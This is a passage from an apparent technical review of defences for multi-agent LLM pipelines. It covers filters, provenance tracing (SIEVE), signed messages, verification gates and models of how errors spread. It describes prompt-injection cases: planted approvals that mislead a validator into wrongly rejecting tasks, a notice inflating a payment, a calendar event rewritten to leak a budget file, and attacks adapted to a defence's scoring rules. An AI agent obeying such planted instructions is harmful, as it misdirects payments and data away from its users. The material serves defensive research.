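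Safin and colleagues therefore placed a filter, another call to the same model, between the researcher and the validator. It removed statements claiming that someone had already approved the task. Wrongful rejections fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. But with the suspicious text gone, the validator also approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), and outside authorisation stopped all three. The filter removed the false statement in 97.2% of hijacked runs, but Safin and colleagues note that their planted approvals were conspicuous. Subtler ones would be harder to remove.

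### Tracing the inputs to an action

A policy may check whether a payment is permitted without checking where the amount came from. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces this origin with code where possible and uses a model only for cases the code cannot resolve.

Before the agent reads any outside content, a model uses the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools to build an "intent graph". The graph lists the expected tool calls, their order, and the expected origin of every parameter, such as a payment's amount or recipient. The origin can be a value in the user's request, a named field in an earlier tool's output, or that whole output.

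Suppose the user asks the payment firm's agent to pay a named supplier the fee in a particular contract record. Code would check a proposed payment as follows.

| Parameter | Expected origin | Proposed value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The user's request | The named supplier | Match |
| Amount | The record's "fee" field, which holds $4,200 | $4,200 | Match |
| Amount | The record's "fee" field, which holds $4,200 | $7,200, from the notice | Mismatch |
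| Amount | A contract in ordinary prose | $4,200 | Unresolved |

If the call fits the graph and all its parameters match, it goes ahead without another model call. A mismatch or an unresolved value goes to a second layer, which also handles unexpected actions, since an agent may have a good reason to depart from the original plan. This layer calculates

score = 0.7N + 0.1R + 0.1P + 0.1(1 − K).

N is a model's estimate of how necessary the action is to the user's task. R measures how relevant the agent's stated reason is to the request, P is the reliability of the source, and K is the risk of the tool. SIEVE approves the action at 0.8 or above, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user about anything in between.

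Even with perfect values for the other three terms, N must reach about 0.71 for automatic approval. Source reliability has a weight of only 0.1, and the tests used a fixed estimate for it because the short tasks provided no history. The first layer therefore checks origin strictly, while the second depends mainly on a model's judgement.

Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE with 320 attacks from AgentLure, a benchmark in which agents must find the details of their task in outside documents. The main test used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

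| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100% | 47.5% |
| IPIGuard | 2.8% | 42.5% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 6.6% | 82.5% | 40.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.7% | 90.0% | 39.1% |
| SIEVE | 5.9% | 97.5% | 43.8% |

IPIGuard, which holds the agent to a plan made in advance, stopped more attacks but prevented most of the ordinary work. SIEVE balanced security and ordinary work better. The completion rates without an attack appear to come from 40 tasks, so SIEVE's lead over ARGUS is only three tasks. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark with more obvious injected commands, SIEVE reduced successful attacks from 12.0% to 0.3%, while task completion without an attack fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

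Checking by code also saved money on model reviews. When Liang and colleagues sent every monitored action to the second layer instead, reviews rose from 2.05 to 3.60 per task, and the share of ordinary tasks completed did not change.

All 19 successful attacks on AgentLure worked because the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source and the attacker had completely replaced the genuine instructions. In one case, a calendar event that should have contained a follow-up task instead contained an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. The agent had the right event, so tracing the instruction to its source revealed nothing wrong. SIEVE would have needed an authenticated copy or some other independent source to detect the change.

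### Several defences together

Paul and Nandy combined signatures, filters and permission limits in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They tested 50 versions of each of 14 kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, grouped by how they entered or spread.

| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the orchestrator |
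|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Filters at each agent's boundary | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Tool access limited by role | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Detection of unusual communication | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four defences | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Signing did nothing against attacks through tool output, because an agent misled by a document still produces a valid signature. Its success against attacks through messages between agents is harder to explain, because in one of these attacks a compromised agent inserts instructions into its own output, which it should be able to sign with its own key. The provenance record sent with each signature may have helped, but Paul and Nandy did not test signing and provenance records separately.

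Together, the four defences reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting each group in the table by its number of attack types gives the same 31.2% without the defences but 3.2% with all four, and the paper does not explain the difference. The reduction is large by either figure, but it was measured on one system of six agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all now old models.

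When Paul and Nandy rewrote failed attacks, they targeted only the instructions in the agents' prompts, not the four new defences, so the comparison favours the new defences. Results against fixed attacks do not carry over to attackers who adapt, who can study a defence and change the attack until it works.

Liang and colleagues ran a limited test of whether attacks could be adapted to get past SIEVE. They gave an attacking model the second layer's scoring rules, its decision threshold and a record of how SIEVE had handled the original attack. The model rewrote each attack only once, and the number of successful attacks rose from 19 to 24 out of 320. The model could change only the wording, not the location of the planted text or the action it requested.

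## Where and when the check should run

The payment firm could check the fee when the reader reports it, after the analyst works out the overrun, or when the memo is finished. An early check involves less text, but it can't catch a mistake that a later agent makes.

### Following an error through four agents

Singh and Pawar measured how hard an error is to find at each stage of a pipeline. They had four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) work on 140 questions about company filings from the FinanceBench dataset. Singh and Pawar falsified 346 figures in the researcher's reports, two or three per question, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

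Two detectors then examined every agent's output. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without any source documents. The other was ordinary code that compared the numbers with the reference answers, evidence from the filings, and the researcher's unaltered text.

| Output examined | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the number matcher | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
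| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection drops most at the first handoff. Once the analyst has turned a wrong cost into a growth rate, a checker has to reverse the calculation to find the error. Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline itself makes errors invisible.

Part of the drop may be more harmless, because a writer who leaves out a false figure also leaves out the error. In a later experiment without any checks, 96.8% of the false figures were in the researcher's text and 60.7% in the final report, a fall of 37%. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 29%. The two experiments used different models, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the undetected errors were no longer in the text. Some may still have done harm through conclusions based on them.

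Better judges catch more errors but still miss some. Reading the researcher's text without sources, Llama-3-70B caught 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B, the best model tested, caught 87.0%. Altered percentages were easier to spot than altered dollar amounts, because a cost that is 15% too high still looks plausible. Without the filing, a judge can only assess plausibility, as the information limit on verdicts implies. Singh and Pawar report no false-alarm rate for these judges, and a judge that flags almost everything would also score well.

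They did not run Qwen on the later stages, but they estimate from GPT-4o's decline that it would catch only 60–65% of the errors in the final report.

### Timing or the power to correct?

The main experiment ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions. The first had no checks. The second compared the numbers in the finished report with reference data. The third ran the same comparison at every handoff and sent the next agent a note about each refuted figure.

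| Result | No check | Final check | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a system verifies at all. The design doesn't support a claim that strong, because it changed two things at once. The gates ran earlier than the final check, and they could also influence the text. The final check had no later agent to correct the report, so the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns must be chance variation between runs.

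The same reasoning applies to the consistency scores. The first two conditions produced their reports in the same way, yet their scores differ by 0.28. The gated reports scored 0.51 below those with a final check but only 0.23 below those with no check, so it is uncertain how much gating reduces consistency.

A fairer test would let the final check send the report back to the writer for one revision. In the earlier experiment, the number matcher still flagged 67.1% of the altered figures in the reviewer's text, compared with 91.9% in the researcher's, so such a revision might have fixed many errors. Early checking probably helps, but less than the gap between 58.4% and 16.2% suggests.

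The gates also had the advantage of comparing each number with reference values that the researchers already held. The payment firm may not have such values, since a firm with a reliable table of correct fees would have little need for a reader. Without that table, a gate has to find the contract before it can check a fee.

Finally, all the planted errors entered just after the first agent. This favours early gates, since there were none from the analyst or the writer for a later gate to catch.

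### Why the survival formula fails

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for how many errors get past a series of gates. If gate *k* misses a share sₖ of the errors, then

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃.

The three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, so the formula gives a survival rate of 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%. The measured rate was 16.2%, and the paper attributes the difference to reformatted numbers, rounding and unit conversion.

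Multiplying the rates is valid only if the gates miss errors independently. The paper's results show that they don't, because the gates together caught 76.9% of the errors, and the other 23.1% got past all of them.

| Share of errors | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first gate | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Caught later, out of those the first gate missed | 57% | 6% |
| Missed by all three gates | 10.6% | 23.1% |

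The first gate missed 85 errors, and the other two caught only five of them. All three gates ran the same program with the same reference data, so a number written in a form that got past one would probably get past the next. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system of coded checks at handoffs, gives a more general reason to distrust estimates that multiply failure rates across stages. Later agents reuse what earlier agents wrote, so failures at successive stages are linked.

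The correct calculation multiplies the share that the first gate misses by the share of those that the second also misses, and so on for each later gate. Here the first gate missed 24.6%, and the two later gates together missed 94% of what reached them, so the combined miss rate was about 23.1% (0.246 × 0.94 ≈ 0.231).

That number still differs from the survival rate, because about 80 false figures got past every gate but only 56 remained in the final reports. Agents happened to leave out at least 24. The gates missed more errors than the formula predicts, but these omissions offset some of the difference, which is part of the reason the formula's 10.6% looks close to the measured 16.2%.

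The 89.3% is also misleading because Singh and Pawar calculated it from all 346 errors, including those already gone from the text. It therefore doesn't show that nearly nine in ten errors are beyond recovery by the last handoff, as they take it to mean. In the gated pipeline, only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the writer's output. The last gate caught 10.7% of the total, or roughly 43% of those that remained. On the same basis, the first gate caught about 78% and the second about 74%.

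These numbers also weaken the advice to spend money on the first gate before any other. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% of the false figures were still in the analyst's text afterwards. The analyst had evidently repeated many of the flagged figures, perhaps while mentioning the correction. The steepest fall, from 70.2% to 24.6%, came after the second gate. No condition used the first gate alone, so its effect without the others is unknown. The prediction that gates would hold survival to 8–12% in a six-agent pipeline is also unsupported, because it comes from the same formula.

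### Corrections that get lost

In 87 of the 266 cases in which a gate caught an error, the next agent removed the false figure from the report but did not add the correct one given in the note. At the payment firm, the analyst would read that $7,200 is wrong and write a memo with no fee in it.

Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value explicitly into the next agent's context. They expect this to close most of the gap but have not tested it. Passing on the fee clause would also give the analyst a reason to accept the correction, but none of the experiment's conditions supplied the source passage.

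A correction also has to last through later steps, since the writer may drop a fee that the analyst got right. If code attached the clause to every message, as with the structured records described earlier, each agent would have a chance to restore the correct figure.

### A model of how a falsehood spreads

Pipelines often have more connections than a simple chain. Xie and colleagues model the spread of one false claim through any network of agents, much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*. In the next round,

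sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

The product runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. β is the probability that one exposure passes on the claim, and δ is the probability that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers those that newly adopt it. If β is 0.4, the analyst adopts the false fee with probability 0.4 after reading one message that states it, and with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 after reading two.

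Like the survival formula, this calculation treats the exposures as independent, which two messages that both repeat the planted notice are not.

When few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if

βρ(A) > δ.

The matrix A records which agents read which others, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections feed back on themselves. It is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 2 for a central agent that exchanges messages with four workers.

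For a one-way chain, this quantity is 0, so the condition can never hold. Yet Xie and colleagues found that a planted error spread to 89% and 100% of the agents in two systems with one-way information flow. The condition describes growth through feedback, but an error can spread down a chain in a single pass. The condition is therefore not useful for assessing a pipeline like the payment firm's.

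The full equation does better, though the evidence for it is mixed. Xie and colleagues first fitted it to the spread of a random codeword among five agents over five rounds, with a typical error of about 3–7 percentage points. Because a codeword has no meaning, this tests how agents copy text, not whether they believe it. On records of real attacks, the typical error was about 17 points.

An error spreads much further when it enters through a central agent. In a system built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of them. In CrewAI, another toolkit, an error reached 100% of agents from the supervisor and 15.9% from a worker. At the payment firm, the analyst is the central agent.

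Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections face more resistance. Correcting the error at step 2 left 1.0 round of contaminated context, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. But this measure counts the false material produced before the correction, so it would be higher for late corrections even if they worked just as well as early ones.

### Sending a false claim back to its author

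Xie and colleagues built a defence that sits between the agents and reads every message. It keeps a "lineage graph", a record of each claim, its source, and the other claims that support or contradict it.

1. A model splits the message into separate claims.
2. A small language classifier compares each claim with those that the graph lists as confirmed. A claim that follows from them passes, and one that contradicts them counts as false.
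3. A claim that does neither is uncertain, and a chosen policy determines whether to verify it with outside evidence.
4. If any claim is false, the whole message goes back to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, the system drops the false claims and releases the rest, with warnings on any that remain uncertain.

The evidence here goes to the agent that made the mistake before any other agent reads the claim, so the deciding agent never has to choose between two conflicting accounts.

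The tests of the defence covered three agent systems, three kinds of task and three styles of attack. The table gives averages and includes two alternatives: agents that review their own messages, and AGrail, a filter that replaces a suspicious message with a placeholder.

| Defence | Final result free of the falsehood | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass uncertain claims on with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
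| Verify uncertain claims from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Verify all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

On average, concentrating the checks on influential agents came within two points of checking everything, at a little over half the cost. The benefit depended on the framework. In LangGraph, which has a central supervisor, 58% of results stayed clean under one style of attack when uncertain claims went through with a warning, compared with 86% when the system verified uncertain claims from influential agents. In AutoGen, where all the agents share one conversation and none is central, the two policies cost about the same and did about equally well.

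AGrail removed text without replacing it, so most of its final results were free of the falsehood but few were useful. The reports with missing figures in Singh and Pawar's experiment were similar.

Another test removed one component at a time. When the system could no longer block and return messages, only 3.1% of results were clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. It still examined every message early and used nearly five times as many tokens as the undefended system. Singh and Pawar's design did not include this combination, an early check that can't enforce its findings.

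Like other such defences, this one depends on a good reference. It verified claims with GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers had built. Wrongly confirming a claim could also cause further errors, because later messages have to agree with confirmed claims. If the system at the payment firm confirmed a fee of $7,200, it would send back the true fee of $4,200 as a contradiction.

The model's estimates suggest that the defence slows the spread without reversing it. In LangGraph, verifying everything cut β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the final share of agents with the false claim fell from 80% to 4%. But the estimate of δ was zero, so βρ(A) was still larger than δ, and the claim might spread further in a longer run.

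### Choosing which steps to check

A firm that can run only one or two checks has to decide where they would help most. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured this by damaging one step at a time. They changed the step's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output, then reran all later steps and recorded how far the final accuracy fell. They did this in more than 100 workflows for reasoning, mathematics and programming, which produced over 15,000 records.

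The last step was the most sensitive to errors, followed by the first, and the steps in between were the least sensitive. Later agents often repaired errors from the middle steps, but no agent came after the last step to repair its errors. Steps that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable. Ro and colleagues therefore check the last step first, then the first step, then the middle steps with the most inputs.

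This order seems to contradict Singh and Pawar, who consider a late gate hardly worth running, but the two experiments tested different conditions. Ro and colleagues planted faults at every step, including the last, and their later agents could often work out the right answer again from the problem. Singh and Pawar planted errors only at the start, and their later agents didn't have the filings they needed to recover the true figure. For the fee, the payment firm's pipeline resembles Singh and Pawar's, so the firm should check the reader's report against the contract. It should also check the final memo, because the writer may miscopy a correct fee.

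Checks also use tokens that the agent could use for its task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a system with a fixed number of tokens per step, which must cover the agent's work, the verifier and one retry. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time when it has all the tokens, and 14% of the time when it gives some up for a check. If the verifier catches half of the failures and the retry fixes half of those, the final failure rate is 10.5%, slightly higher than with no check. A verifier that catches 80% of the failures would lower the rate to 8.4%.

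One way to run fewer checks is to check only the cases on which agents disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) compares checking close votes with checking random cases, keeping the expected number of checks the same. But three agents that read the planted notice would all vote for $7,200, so checking only close votes would skip the case that most needed a check.

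### When the correction arrives late

In a system that runs in a loop, agents keep revising their views while a verifier is still at work on what they wrote earlier. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asks whether the resulting corrections can do harm. The model in the paper treats each agent's belief as a number, such as an estimate of a cost, and follows its distance from the truth:

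e(t+1) = e(t) − ηLe(t) − ηκe(t − d) + ηg.

Here e(t) is the list of the agents' errors in round *t*, and η is the size of each adjustment. The term with L, a matrix built from the network, pulls each agent towards its neighbours, some of which are fixed at the truth. The term with κ is the verifier's correction, which responds to the error from *d* rounds ago. The last term, g, is a constant push from faulty agents.

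If influence between agents is mutual, Itkin proves that the system separates into independent equations of one simple form. Without the constant push, each is

x(t+1) = ax(t) − kx(t − d),

where *a* is the share of the error that remains after the agents have influenced each other, and k = ηκ is the strength of the correction.

Suppose the payment firm's agents are estimating the cost of a job that will actually cost $4,200, and their estimate has been $7,200 for several rounds, an error of $3,000. When *a* is 1, only the verifier reduces the error, which changes as follows.

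| Round | Immediate correction, k = 0.8 | Two rounds late, k = 0.3 | Two rounds late, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 | $600 | $2,100 | $600 |
| 2 | $120 | $1,200 | −$1,800 |
| 3 | $24 | $300 | −$4,200 |
| 4 | $5 | −$330 | −$4,680 |
| 6 | $0 | −$780 | $120 |
| 8 | $0 | −$474 | $6,456 |

In the last column, most of the error is gone after one round. The verifier is still responding to the old $3,000, so it keeps pushing the estimate down well past the truth. By the time it responds to the overshoot, the error is large in the other direction, and the swings grow. The weaker correction also overshoots, but its swings die out.

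For *a* between 0 and 1, Itkin proves an exact limit that *k* must stay below for the error to settle. For delays of two rounds or more, that limit falls as the delay grows. As *a* approaches 1, the limit approaches 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), where *d* is the delay in rounds. This is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two, 0.45 for three and 0.28 for five. A slow verifier therefore has to correct more gently. The theorem holds for this linear equation but does not show that language models follow it. It also does not apply to a pipeline that runs once from start to finish, because nothing there receives repeated corrections.

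The paper's second theorem is about where to place a limited number of correctors. Adding them one at a time, each where it helps most, achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction in a simplified measure of error. Itkin has not tested this rule with language models.

The clearest experiment on delay used eight questions with numerical answers and six open models. A program that knew the true answer calculated a correction from either the current estimate or the one from five rounds earlier, and the agents were instructed in the prompt to follow it. With *k* at 0.5, the theory predicts stability without the delay and growing swings with it. The estimates landed clearly on both sides of the truth in 58–100% of the delayed runs, depending on the model, and in at most 4% of the runs without delay. Agents can therefore carry out a delayed correction rule when given one, but the experiment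 doesn't show that a real verifier, which reads evidence and writes a comment, behaves like that rule.

Factual answers might behave differently. The first version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (June 2026) claimed that answers grounded in facts eliminate the instability. It argued that the error of a factual answer can fall to zero but not below it, so without a continuing source of falsehood, a late correction can't overshoot and the system stays at the truth once it gets there.

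Itkin dropped the claim in the September revision, which gives a counterexample. If something keeps pushing the agents towards a falsehood, the error can cycle without going below zero, for example through the values 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and back to 0. The verifier reduces the error and stops correcting when it detects none, and then the error grows again. A planted notice that stays in the folder could keep pushing the agents in this way.

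A new experiment with 400 factual questions did not establish whether delaying the verifier makes errors fluctuate more or less. Three agents debated alongside four fixed peers that always gave wrong answers, and the verifier responded either at once or five rounds late. The agents often declined to answer, and because a missing answer is neither true nor false, the data are compatible with either effect. On one set of questions, 59.8% of the answers were correct with immediate checking and 61.2% with the delay. On the other, the figures were 78.1% and 79.1%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

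A system can avoid stale corrections without making every agent wait for the verifier. In Ro and colleagues' system, later agents start work while the check is still running. If the verifier changes the output substantially, the system discards the work that depended on it and restarts from the last verified version. The system can often keep the early work, since for most verifiers and tasks the checked output matched the original more than 60% of the time. Working ahead cut running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting. This approach suits a draft memo, which the firm can discard, but the check on the fee would still have to finish before the money leaves the firm's account, because restarting would not undo the payment.
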